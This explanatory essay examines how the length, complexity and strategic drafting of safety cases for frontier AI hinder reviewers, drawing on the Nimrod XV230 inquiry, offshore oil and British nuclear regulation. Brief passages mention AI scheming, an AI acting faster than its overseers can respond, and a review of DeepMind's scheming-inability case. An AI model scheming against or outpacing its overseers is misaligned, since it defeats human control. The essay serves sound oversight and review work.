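# How length, complexity and strategic drafting make safety cases hard to challenge, and what can be done about it

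## What a safety case is and what it takes to challenge one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. Companies in nuclear power, rail, defence, and offshore oil and gas write them before large decisions, such as whether to build a plant or bring a system into service. Since 2024, researchers and some AI companies have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

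As *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes, a much-cited definition of a safety case comes from the British military's Defence Standard 00-56. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a version that asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case. A case that only its authors can follow does not meet that definition, even if the engineering behind it is sound.

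*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for frontier AI, describes three roles in sequence. The developer, which builds the system, writes the case. A reviewer from outside the team that wrote it then tests it. The reviewer can be a regulator, an auditor, an outside researcher or an internal challenger. The case then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board of directors, though a regulator may both review and decide. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. To do so, the developer has to explain why the information in the case is enough. Supplying relevant information or a checklist of good practices is not sufficient.

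### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a developer wants to offer a modest language model to the public over the internet. (The model and its test results are invented.) The top claim is that the release poses no unacceptable risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. The developer uses a threshold from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which counts a risk as unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. The developer then divides the top claim into smaller ones, including the claim that the model cannot break into a well-defended company network, either alone or in the hands of an amateur. The only evidence for that claim is a single test result, in which the model got into none of 20 simulated networks.

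The claim is what the developer asserts, the test result is the evidence, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. Here the developer reasons that the simulated networks are no harder to enter than real ones, that the testers got as much out of the model as an attacker would, and that any catastrophic attack would have to get through a network of this kind. The point about the testers is a load-bearing assumption, so if it fails, the top claim fails too.

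The case depends mostly on its argument. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent on such networks would still fail on all 20 about one time in twenty, since 0.86 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.05. Failing on all 20 is therefore too coarse a result to support a claim about one chance in ten million without a good deal of reasoning.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) draws the same distinctions for its inspectors. ONR's *Safety cases* gives a typical claim: nuclear fuel stays intact as a barrier to radioactive release in normal operation and in anticipated faults. The evidence consists of calculations, experiments and operating records. ONR does not prescribe a notation, and it tells inspectors to look for a logical argument supported by evidence, whatever the format.

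The argument is also the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template for frontier AI that links the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly to evidence, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. A reader can check whether the evidence is accurate but has no stated reasoning to dispute.

A case also needs a scope, the conditions under which it holds. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. The developer has to write a new case if changes exceed those margins.

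### Why goal-based regulation depends on a reviewer

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli and colleagues describe this as part of a wider move from compliance-based to goal-based regulation. In compliance-based regulation, the regulator writes design rules and an inspector checks that the operator has followed them. In goal-based regulation, the regulator sets the outcome and leaves the method to the operator, who knows the plant better and can change methods faster than a regulator can rewrite rules. Offshore oil and the railways adopted safety cases after the disasters of the late 1980s, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

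Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases suit frontier AI because the technology changes quickly, most of the expertise sits inside a handful of companies, and those companies can afford the work. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge drawbacks. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, whereas rules are usually public, clear-cut and manageable in length. Judging a safety case also takes discretion, so a weak one can pass.

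An inspector can check whether a company has obeyed a rule without understanding why the rule exists. Under goal-based regulation, the developer chooses the method, so a reviewer can only examine the developer's argument that the method works. If no reviewer can dispute that argument, the developer is in effect assessing its own safety. Buhl and colleagues conclude from the experience of other industries that a capable review body is essential. They warn decision-makers against relying on safety cases before reviewers have the capacity to judge them.

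Safety cases are widely used, but it is not settled how much good they do, even with competent review. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that industries have adopted it on face validity rather than conclusive evidence. Most practitioners think it works, which is some evidence that it does, but they also write the cases.

Researchers also disagree about how a reviewer should dispute a safety case. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could commission a third party to write a "risk case" arguing the opposite side. Feakins and colleagues reply that British defence authorities have already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. With or without a risk case, someone has to be able to challenge the developer's argument in detail.

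### The five steps of a challenge

A reviewer who wants to dispute a safety case has to do five things, in this order.

1. Find the claim. The reviewer needs a statement definite enough to be false. "The model cannot break into a well-defended company network" will do once the developer has said what "well-defended" means. Definitions are not a formality: *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) records that the reviewers had to supply their own definition of "severe harm".

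2. Find what the claim rests on. This means the smaller claims, the reasoning and the assumptions, including the ones that the developer regards as too obvious to write down. The reviewer asks whether the top claim would really follow if all the smaller ones were true. In the example, this is where the assumption about the testers should come to light.

3. Obtain the evidence. A line saying that the model failed on 20 networks is a summary. The reviewer needs the report behind it, with the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring script, and may need access to the model as well.

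4. Test the evidence. The reviewer can rerun part of the evaluation, give the model better tools, check the statistics or look for a counterexample. Nobody can repeat everything, so Buhl and colleagues recommend verifying selected pieces, for instance by reproducing some of the capability tests.

5. Get an answer before the decision. The developer has to correct the case, rebut the objection or concede it, and the person deciding has to see which of these happened.

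The last step is easy to neglect because people can mistake a recorded objection for a resolved one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of doubts, each tied to a numbered claim. One claim is that AI agents under oversight cannot cause harm unless they are as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The recorded doubt is that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, in which case stealth hardly matters. Its status is "Acknowledged, unresolved". Such an entry shows a decision-maker where the case needs more evidence or a better argument, though it does not mean that the case will fail.

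A safety case is open to challenge when a competent reviewer can complete all five steps in the time available. Each step depends on the one before. For example, a reviewer who has not worked out what a claim rests on does not know which evidence to ask for. All five steps also take from the same limited time, so a reviewer who spends a week locating the claims has a week less to test them.

"Before the decision" can refer to several points in a project. ONR expects an adequate safety case before a nuclear project moves from one stage to the next, from design through construction and operation to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on release. By then, the developer has already made the training choices that an objection might have changed.

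### Volume, complexity and strategic drafting

Three obstacles get in a reviewer's way, and they do so at different steps.

Volume is the amount of material relative to the hours a reviewer has. It blocks the first step because the important claims are mixed in with irrelevant pages, and the fourth because reading uses up the time for testing. If the result on the 20 networks appears on page 412 of a 900-page submission (all the documents that a developer hands over for review), a reviewer who reads patiently will find it, but few have the time. More hours or more reviewers would solve most of the problem.

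Complexity is how many links join the claims, assumptions and evidence, and how tangled those links are. A ten-page case can be more complex in this sense than a thousand-page equipment inventory. Complexity blocks the second and third steps. The reviewer can find the claim but cannot trace it to its evidence, so extra hours help less than they would with a case that is only long. For example, the result on the 20 networks might be in an appendix that relies on a separate report about prompting, which relies on tests of an earlier model. ONR lists sets of documents that "do not function effectively together as a whole" among the symptoms of a poor case.

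Safety cases are likely to become more complex as models improve. The example above is an inability argument, in which the developer claims the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. Buhl and colleagues expected that developers would be unable to rely on such arguments once models became capable enough, and would argue instead that safeguards work or that the model can be trusted. Those cases have more parts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups the company's protections into four layers, and the company relies on different layers during research, internal use and public release. A reviewer would have to check whether each layer works and whether layers could fail together.

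Strategic drafting covers choices of wording, order, emphasis or omission that make a case harder to dispute, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A vague claim blocks the first step, an unwritten assumption blocks the second, and an omitted result blocks the third. For example, the sentence "testing found no evidence that the model can compromise realistic networks" would be true whether the model failed on 20 networks or the testers tried only one for an afternoon. Reviewers usually know when a submission is too long or too complex, but they may never notice what the drafting has concealed, even with ample time and well-organised documents.

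All of this can happen without bad faith. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists both confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as hazards for developers who write their own cases. The inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 criticised "self-fulfilling prophesies", cases written to show that a system was safe without examining why it might not be. An engineer who ran the test with ten attempts per network might write that the model "could not" get in. She and the colleagues who check the draft know about the ten attempts, so the phrase seems accurate to them, but an outside reader will take it to mean that the model would fail under any conditions.

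Leaving intent out of the definition helps reviewers, who can rarely prove a motive but can point to a sentence and ask how many attempts were made.

### Who writes and reads frontier AI safety cases in late 2026

The developer writes the safety case, and many of its expected readers work for the same company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Several senior managers would review the document and each could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The guidelines cover training but not deployment, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November OpenAI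 was reporting that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. An internal advisory group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

A veto gives an internal reader real power over the fifth step but helps less with the fourth. Buhl and colleagues observe that a company's more independent reviewers tend to have less time and less hands-on knowledge of its models.

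The readership for safety cases outside the companies is still forming. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents the method as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for audits by qualified third parties, and adds that these auditors would benefit from transparency rules that push companies to make claims worth verifying. Regulators are another audience for company safety documents, and OpenAI (2026) has published a governance framework that relates its practices to Californian and European requirements. Finding enough qualified reviewers may be harder. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) describes the pool as small and partly overlapping with the laboratories under review.

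Outsiders more often see a system card, the document that an AI developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A system card can contain the same test result as a safety case, but it might report that the model entered none of 20 simulated networks and leave readers to work out which conclusion about safety depends on that figure. Buhl and colleagues think that system cards arguably make inability arguments already, without spelling them out, and suggest that developers begin by writing those arguments down. Until a developer does so, a critic has to reconstruct the reasoning before attacking it, and the developer can reply that it never reasoned that way. The card also comes out after the developer has decided to release the model.

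## What defence and nuclear experience shows about long safety cases

British regulators still teach the failed safety case for the Nimrod MR2, a Royal Air Force (RAF) maritime reconnaissance aircraft, as a warning. It was finished in 2005, the year before one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan. ONR reprints the lessons in an appendix to its guide for nuclear inspectors, and *MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases for aircraft, has a chapter on them. The order of events suggests that the fatal hazard was not lost in the paperwork, although the inquiry into the accident strongly criticised the length of military safety cases.

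### The fire on XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was flying a mission over Helmand Province. Soon after the aircraft refuelled in the air from a Tristar tanker, the crew received two warnings almost together, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke in the elevator bay. Within a minute the cabin lost pressure. The pilots sent a Mayday call and turned for Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died.

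Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, led the official inquiry and published its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he told an offshore industry conference that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire. It had broken out in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

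The fire on the Nimrod started when fuel met a hot pipe. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the executive summary of the Review, Haddon-Cave traces the design flaw to three modifications. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a duct that carried hot air across the aircraft. In about 1979 British Aerospace connected a cooling system to it, and in about 1989 the same company installed permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. The first two changes put pipes at some 400 degrees in the bottom of the fuselage, close to fuel. The third created a new way for fuel to escape. Haddon-Cave thought the most likely source of the fire was an overflow during refuelling, and the next most likely was a leaking fuel coupling.

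The flaw had therefore existed in its final form for about twelve years when work on the safety case began in 2001.

### How hazard H73 got past three organisations

BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) office that managed the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. None of the aircrew or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, took part, and very few knew that a safety case existed.

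At the end of its two phases, BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards it had listed "open", meaning that nobody had finished dealing with them, and 30 per cent "unclassified", meaning that nobody had assigned them a category of risk. The two groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire started by the hot-air duct, was in both. For many of the open hazards, the reports contained only a vague recommendation for further work.

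Haddon-Cave found that several people then had the chance to notice.

1. BAE Systems presented its work at handover meetings in 2004. It gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.
2. QinetiQ sent someone with an inadequate briefing to the critical meeting. It later signed off the work without having read any of the BAE Systems reports.
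3. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge. It did not read the reports carefully or check them in any other way, and it signed them off too.
4. The project team then had to settle the outstanding hazards itself. It put H73 in the category "Tolerable".

Army Technology reported the team leader's evidence about that last step. The team had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable", but he said they should have chosen a higher grade, which would have required further action.

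In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

He concluded that if the safety case had been written with proper skill and care, it would have identified the fire risk, the MOD would have dealt with it, and XV230 would not have been lost. Such judgements are easier with hindsight, but this one is stronger than most because BAE Systems had already listed the hazard.

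### Did length hide the hazard, or did belief?

Haddon-Cave's account does not suggest that length hid H73. Nobody in it looked for the fire risk and ran out of time before finding it. QinetiQ's staff had not opened the reports, so a short one would have got past them too. The project team reached H73 in the third phase but misjudged it. The open hazards were not hard to find either. A count of hazards by status would have fitted on half a page and shown that four in ten were unfinished.

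The belief that the Nimrod was already safe explains more of what happened than the length of the documents does. Haddon-Cave wrote that people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that this assumption fatally undermined the work. People who believe that have little reason to finish an analysis, read one or question a comfortable risk category, and all of these failures occurred, across three organisations. When Haddon-Cave explains in his summary how H73 got through, he does not blame the documents' length.

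The belief rested on weak evidence. Thirty years without a disaster is good evidence against faults that often cause trouble, but much weaker evidence against rare ones. By 2004 the Nimrod had also flown with permanent refuelling equipment for only about 15 of those years. Even with an 18 per cent chance of such a fire each year, a fleet would get through 15 years without one about one time in twenty (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). The record was not clean either, as Haddon-Cave found a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that people had come to regard as normal.

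Concealment at the handover and financial pressure were causes alongside the belief. The concealment was an omission of the kind that strategic drafting covers, although it took place in a meeting. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, records that the MOD's logistics organisation aimed to cut its output costs by 20 per cent between 2000 and 2005/06. Haddon-Cave thought that cuts and reorganisation had distracted the MOD from airworthiness in the years when the safety case was being prepared.

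Length still played an indirect part. In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave included among several unchecked assumptions the idea that the safety regime must be sound because it was so elaborate. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, described the product as a large amount of paper saying the aircraft was safe, which the parties signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. A thick report can reassure people who have not read it, because it looks as if a lot of checking went into it. On this account, most of the harm came from the belief that the aircraft was safe, which the length of the paperwork helped to sustain.

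A page limit alone would probably not have saved XV230, because the project team could have written "Tolerable" next to H73 in a short document too. Requiring the presenter to open the meeting with the number of unfinished hazards might have done more, as might requiring the reviewer to show that he had read the reports. One accident is not enough to show how often length alone conceals a hazard, and nobody has short safety cases for the same aircraft to compare.

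### Twelve shortcomings and seven traps

Haddon-Cave's complaint about length applied to military safety cases in general. In his 2017 speech he repeated the Review's list of twelve shortcomings. The right-hand column below gives the obstacle that each one mainly describes, where "drafting" means strategic drafting.

| Shortcoming | What goes wrong | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic length | The case is repetitive and full of impenetrable detail | Length |
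| Obscure language | Readers cannot follow the text | Drafting |
| Wood for the trees | Trivial hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones | Drafting |
| Archaeology | Authors collect design papers from decades ago | Neither |
| Routine outsourcing | Consultants who may never have visited the aircraft write the case | Neither |
| Lack of operator input | Crews and maintainers have little or no say | Neither |
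| Disproportion | The case costs far more than the risk or modification warrants | Neither |
| Ignoring age | Authors analyse the aircraft as designed and leave out wear | Neither |
| Compliance only | Authors fill in a routine format to satisfy a rule | Neither |
| Audits of process | Auditors check how a team produced the case and not whether it is right | Neither |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Authors argue for safety and do not ask what could make the aircraft unsafe | Drafting |
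| Not a living document | Nobody uses the case once it is finished | Neither |

He also recommended avoiding seven traps that Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, set out in an article, "Are Safety Cases Working?".

| Trap | What goes wrong | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Apologetic safety case | Authors explain away awkward facts so that nobody has to redesign the system | Drafting |
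| Document-centric view | The team sets out to produce a document and forgets the argument | Neither |
| Approximation to the truth | Authors smooth over the exceptions | Drafting |
| Prescriptive safety case | A routine parade of detail takes the place of an argument | Length |
| Shelf-ware | The case is so unapproachable that nobody opens it again | Neither |
| Imbalance of skills | The team has people who can write a case and nobody who can challenge one | Neither |
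| Illusion of pictures | Large coloured diagrams make authors and readers overconfident | Drafting |

Two of the nineteen entries are mainly about length, six are about drafting and eleven are about neither. Some could be sorted differently. Archaeology, outsourcing and the document-centric view all produce surplus pages, but counting them under length would raise its total only to five. Most of the list concerns who writes the case, what they want from it and how anyone checks it, and cutting pages does not change these things.

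Kelly's example of an approximation to the truth is close to what happened with the Nimrod. In the example, a diagram contains the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, with a reference to the hazard log. The claim looks complete, and few readers will check it against the log. A reader who checked the Nimrod's log would have found H73.

The illusion of pictures concerns complexity as well as presentation. Haddon-Cave had seen argument diagrams yards long and warned that complexity offers false comfort. Kelly argues that the number of boxes in a diagram does not indicate the quality of the reasoning.

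A former inspector of railways told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, led by the judge Lord Cullen, that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen also noticed that railway safety cases tended to become bureaucratic. He thought a case need only name the methods used and say where to find the details. The inquiry's reports began to appear in 2001, so the main criticisms were already in print in the year that work on the Nimrod safety case began.

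### The six principles of the Nimrod Review

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when used properly, and he did not want to abolish them. He recommended that military safety cases follow six principles, abbreviated as SHAPED, most of which address a problem on his list.

- Succinct. Each type of aircraft should have one concise case that lasts for its whole life.
- Home-grown. The regulator and the armed services should write the case themselves, with a major role for front-line maintainers and operators.
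- Accessible. The people who fly and repair the aircraft should be able to get hold of the case. Haddon-Cave had found cases stored in databases that they could not readily use.
- Proportionate. Cost and effort should match the risk.
- Easy to understand. Plain language should replace the obscure kind.
- Document-lite. A single register of risks should back up the case, in place of a pile of reports.

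He also wanted to rename the safety case a "Risk Case", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk and not to assume safety. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid had similarly argued that no system is absolutely safe, so a case's top claim should be that the risks are controlled, and the case should show where someone still has to act. An author who has to list the remaining problems would find it harder to leave H73 in a log. The new name does not seem to have lasted, as the MAA still uses the term "safety case".

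The home-grown principle needs some care when applied outside the armed forces. Haddon-Cave was responding to consultants who had little practical knowledge of the aircraft, and writing the safety case in-house solves that problem. But it does not correct a shared belief that the system is safe, which may be strongest among the people who built the system or work with it every day. Frontier AI companies already write their own safety cases, so they follow the principle but are still at risk of assuming their systems are safe.

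Elsewhere in the Review, he calls for what he named a questioning culture as the remedy for that belief. People at every stage should ask "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?". In 2013 he also spoke in favour of the awkward person at the back of the room. Such questions would have exposed the state of the Nimrod safety case in 2004, whatever its length.

### Eight hundred pages offshore

The offshore oil industry gives clearer evidence about length, because critics there are complaining about ordinary safety cases, not ones linked to an accident. Britain introduced offshore safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor (2018), two Aberdeen consultants, wrote that safety cases ran to 800 to 1,000 pages and had become too unwieldy for anyone except a regulator or a safety professional.

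They blamed a rule that a case must be self-contained, with everything a reader needs to judge whether the operator meets the regulations. The readers who matter for approval are specialists, and each wants detail at the level of their own field. The regulator's website listed 19 assessment templates and guides, on topics from diving to corrosion to occupational health.

Thompson and Taylor give the example of a process integrity specialist who might want to know how an installation protects its vessels from excess pressure. The specialist could reasonably ask for a dozen items, including the types of relief valve, the settings of alarms and trips, the calculation behind each valve's size, the temperature drop when a valve opens and the piping diagrams. An electrical specialist can produce a similar list, so the case grows with each specialism, even though no single page looks unreasonable.

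Some of the content has little to do with major accidents. One set of regulations requires information on room temperature, windows, lavatories and washbasins in the same document as the analysis of fires and explosions. The description of the safety management system alone can run to well over 100 pages. This is Haddon-Cave's wood-for-the-trees problem, caused here by a rule about contents that was not written to hide anything.

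Thompson and Taylor still accept that writing a safety case during design reduces the risk of major accidents. They argue for a shorter document built around the equipment that prevents major accidents, with links to the rest, and they suggest a light version for the workforce. They oppose a standard template because they think it would turn the work into box-ticking. Their evidence is professional experience, and they do not measure whether installations with longer cases have more accidents.

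A more recent estimate is lower, at 400 to 800 pages for offshore cases. It comes from the Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, an account of a June 2026 meeting of about 30 senior practitioners, which also says that very few of the workers these cases protect will ever read one. Neither figure comes from a survey, so the difference does not show that cases have become shorter.

The same meeting heard that the environmental impact assessment for Sizewell C, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, runs to 44,000 pages. That is 55 times the length of an 800-page offshore safety case. The assessment is not a safety case, so it shows only how much paperwork British approval of a reactor can involve.

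Page counts for nuclear safety cases are hard to compare. ONR uses "safety case" to mean all the documents that demonstrate safety, down to test records and computer-code checks, and notes that companies differ over which documents they count. One company could count only the few hundred pages of the top-level report, another could include everything beneath it, and both would be right. Anyone who quotes or limits the length of a safety case has to say which documents the number includes.

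### Why safety cases grow

Engineers complained about the growth of safety cases well before the offshore and nuclear reviews, and part of that growth reflects more complex systems. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, observed that safety-related systems were becoming more integrated and complex while certification standards required more extensive analysis. A more complicated system may justify a longer case. The other causes of growth have more to do with the people who write, buy and approve the case than with the system.

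Fear of rejection is probably the strongest reason safety cases grow long. British law requires operators to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, a standard that leaves room for judgement. According to practitioners at the Hazards Forum, operators have come to read it as "as low as the regulator will permit". Inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation, and operators who ask for clarity are sometimes told that only a court can settle the point. An operator that guesses wrong bears the consequences alone, so it makes sense to put in more than the rules require and avoid arguing.

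The timing of approval adds to this. Once the offshore regulator accepts a case, the acceptance lasts for the life of the installation. Thompson and Taylor explain that the regulator can then comment only on material changes and failures to follow the case. An inspector who wants a detail in the document therefore has one good opportunity to ask for it, and the operator, who wants acceptance, has little reason to refuse.

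Contractors may also gain from volume, because a customer who has not read a safety case can still see how thick it is. Haddon-Cave said that much of the length in military cases was for "invoice justification" and to give the document a "thud factor", the noise it makes on a desk. He described consultants who churned out paperwork in back offices, called it "bumpf" among themselves and charged large sums for it. Thompson and Taylor, who are consultants, ask whether offshore safety cases have become a way to keep people like them in well-paid work.

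The rules for safety cases also accumulate. Between 1992 and 2015 the number of offshore safety case regulations grew from 17 to 41, and the number of schedules, which state what a case must contain, grew from 8 to 14. Thompson and Taylor found much consultation on the last revision, which brought in a European directive, but no sign that anyone had reviewed whether the existing rules reduced accidents. The Hazards Forum heard that other industries also add new requirements without removing old ones. Operators themselves remove little from their safety cases, even pages that nobody needs, because a revision can reopen questions that the regulator had already settled.

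Having several sets of rules leads to duplication. An operator describes its management system in its own manuals and again in the safety case, sometimes in an idealised form that matches the assessment template better than it matches practice on the platform. This is worse for the reviewer than extra length alone, because the two descriptions can disagree, and it takes time to find out which one the workforce follows.

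Each of these reasons for adding a page makes sense to the person who adds it, so general appeals for brevity have had little effect. An operator will cut a paragraph once it expects that the inspector won't ask for it.

### The nuclear reset of 2025 and 2026

The British government has tried to change that expectation in the nuclear industry. The Prime Minister commissioned an independent taskforce, which published the Nuclear Regulatory Review in November 2025. According to the Hazards Forum's summary, the Review found that the industry paid more attention to documents than to safety and resisted new ideas. The Prime Minister spoke of a mindset that puts process over outcome. The Review called for companies to fundamentally change how they develop safety cases, to eliminate duplication and make the cases simpler.

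The diagnosis is close to Haddon-Cave's complaint about "paper safety" in 2009, but the purpose is wider. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* links the change to the ambition to build nuclear capacity faster and more cheaply without weakening safety standards. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents so that people would see the hazards. A government may also want them because they save time, and the two aims can conflict. Removing a repeated description of the management system serves both, but removing the record of how an engineer dealt with an awkward result would save time while leaving the reviewer less able to check the case.

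In June 2026 ONR rewrote its guidance to inspectors, issuing TAG-001, a technical assessment guide on safety cases that replaces TAG-050 and TAG-051. Starting with inspectors is sensible if operators write for the inspector they expect to meet.

Under TAG-001, the company that runs the plant is the owner and main user of the safety case, so the case should meet that company's needs while still allowing independent review. It should avoid unnecessary complexity and leave out matters that do not affect safety. The people who will use the case should help to prepare it, which is the lesson of RAF Kinloss. Companies should identify and archive documents that no longer belong to the current case.

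Several passages deal with duplication. A safety case may refer to work a company has done under other laws instead of repeating it. Some radiation work on nuclear sites resembles work in hospitals and universities and has no significant effect on nuclear safety. Meeting the general radiation rules is usually enough for this work. Inspectors should judge a case on the available information, wherever the company has put it.

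TAG-001's guidance on weaknesses is the part most relevant to the Nimrod. ONR expects a case to give a balanced view of what its authors know, identify potential weaknesses in the design or in the case itself, and explain how the company is dealing with any outstanding issue that matters for safety. A summary that left out the open hazards would not meet that standard. ONR also warns against the opposite fault of piling one pessimistic assumption on another until the result no longer describes the plant. TAG-001 also covers the overall safety report at the top of a case, the assumptions carried from one stage of a project to the next, and the disclosure of any use of AI in writing the case.

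New guidance may not be enough. ONR's previous guide, now withdrawn, already had one appendix on common problems with safety cases and another on the Nimrod shortcomings and traps. Inspectors and companies had those warnings, yet the taskforce still found a sector preoccupied with paperwork. TAG-001 may do better because it changes what inspectors should ask for. Once operators submit shorter cases, they will be able to tell from the inspectors' questions whether it has worked.

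ONR planned to extend the reset later in 2026 to its Safety Assessment Principles, the broader criteria that inspectors use to judge a case. TAG-001 refers to these principles throughout.

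## How much of a submission a review can check

A review team can estimate before it starts how many claims it will have time to test, based on how many people it has and for how many days, how fast they read, and how long a proper test of one claim takes. A proper test includes obtaining the evidence and testing it, which are the third and fourth steps of a challenge.

### The hours in a review

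Suppose four people each work 20 days, with six useful hours a day. That makes 480 hours, about the same as the four person-months outside reviewers spent on a Google DeepMind safety case. Meetings, document requests and the final write-up take 80 hours, which leaves 400. Each person reads the whole submission at 15 pages an hour, and testing one claim takes 16 hours. These rates are assumptions, and a real team could substitute its own.

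The number of claims the team can test is then:

tests = (hours available − people × pages ÷ pages per hour) ÷ hours per test

| Pages in submission | Hours spent reading | Hours left for testing | Claims tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80 | 320 | 20 |
| 900 | 240 | 160 | 10 |
| 1,500 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

Reading a 1,500-page submission leaves the team no time for tests. It could save time by giving each page to only one person. A 900-page submission would then take 60 hours to read, leaving enough time for 21 tests. But nobody would have read the whole case, and the person assigned the chapter on safeguards might not notice that it relies on a result in a chapter assigned to someone else.

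For a 300-page submission, the time each test takes matters more than reading speed. If the team doubled its reading rate to 30 pages an hour, perhaps with AI tools, it could test 22 claims instead of 20. The team could test only eight if each test took 40 hours because it had to build better tools for the model and rerun the evaluation. A developer who supplies working scoring scripts and complete logs may therefore help reviewers more than one who cuts 50 pages.

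### One false assumption among 500

Longer cases also tend to contain more assumptions, which can make a fault harder to find even if reading them takes no time. Suppose a case has exactly one false assumption that its conclusion depends on, and the team tests 20 assumptions picked at random. If the case has 50 assumptions, the chance of testing the false one is 20 in 50, or 40 per cent. If it has 500, the chance is 4 per cent. The 450 extra assumptions are all true, so a critic could not object to any of them, yet they cut the chance of testing the false one to a tenth of what it was. To get back to 40 per cent, the team would have to test 200 assumptions, which would take 3,200 hours.

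Competent reviewers do not choose assumptions at random, and a quick screening can greatly improve their chance of testing the false one. Spending ten minutes on each of the 500 assumptions would take about 83 hours and leave time for 14 full tests. If the screening produced a shortlist of 50 that included the false assumption, the chance of testing it would be 28 per cent, seven times the chance with random selection. On the Nimrod, hazard H73 was open and unclassified, so even a crude screening would have shortlisted it. But if the false assumption looks harmless, the reviewers will leave it off the shortlist and not test it.

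Links between assumptions can help the reviewer too. Suppose a safety case has 500 assumptions, and 25 of them each rest on an evaluation in which the developer used the same poor prompts. If checking any one of those 25 would expose the problem, a reviewer who tests 20 assumptions at random has about a 65 per cent chance of finding it.

The extra assumptions may also be false. If one in every 50 is false, a case with 500 has ten false ones, and 20 random tests have a 34 per cent chance of finding at least one, which is not much worse than 40 per cent. Whether padding protects the developer then depends on how people respond to the discovery. If a single false assumption makes the decision-maker doubt the whole case, padding it with shaky material gives the developer little protection. But if the developer only repairs the one that the reviewers found, the other nine remain in the case.

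All these percentages hold only if a test always exposes a false assumption. If it does so only half the time, the original figures drop to 20 and 2 per cent.

### The length of system cards

System cards give some idea of how much material AI companies now publish with a model. Readers of Anthropic's cards for its Claude models reported the page counts below. The sources, in date order, are Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*; the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*; ypyl (2026), in *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*; *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong; and Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

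| Models covered | Published | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | More than 200 |

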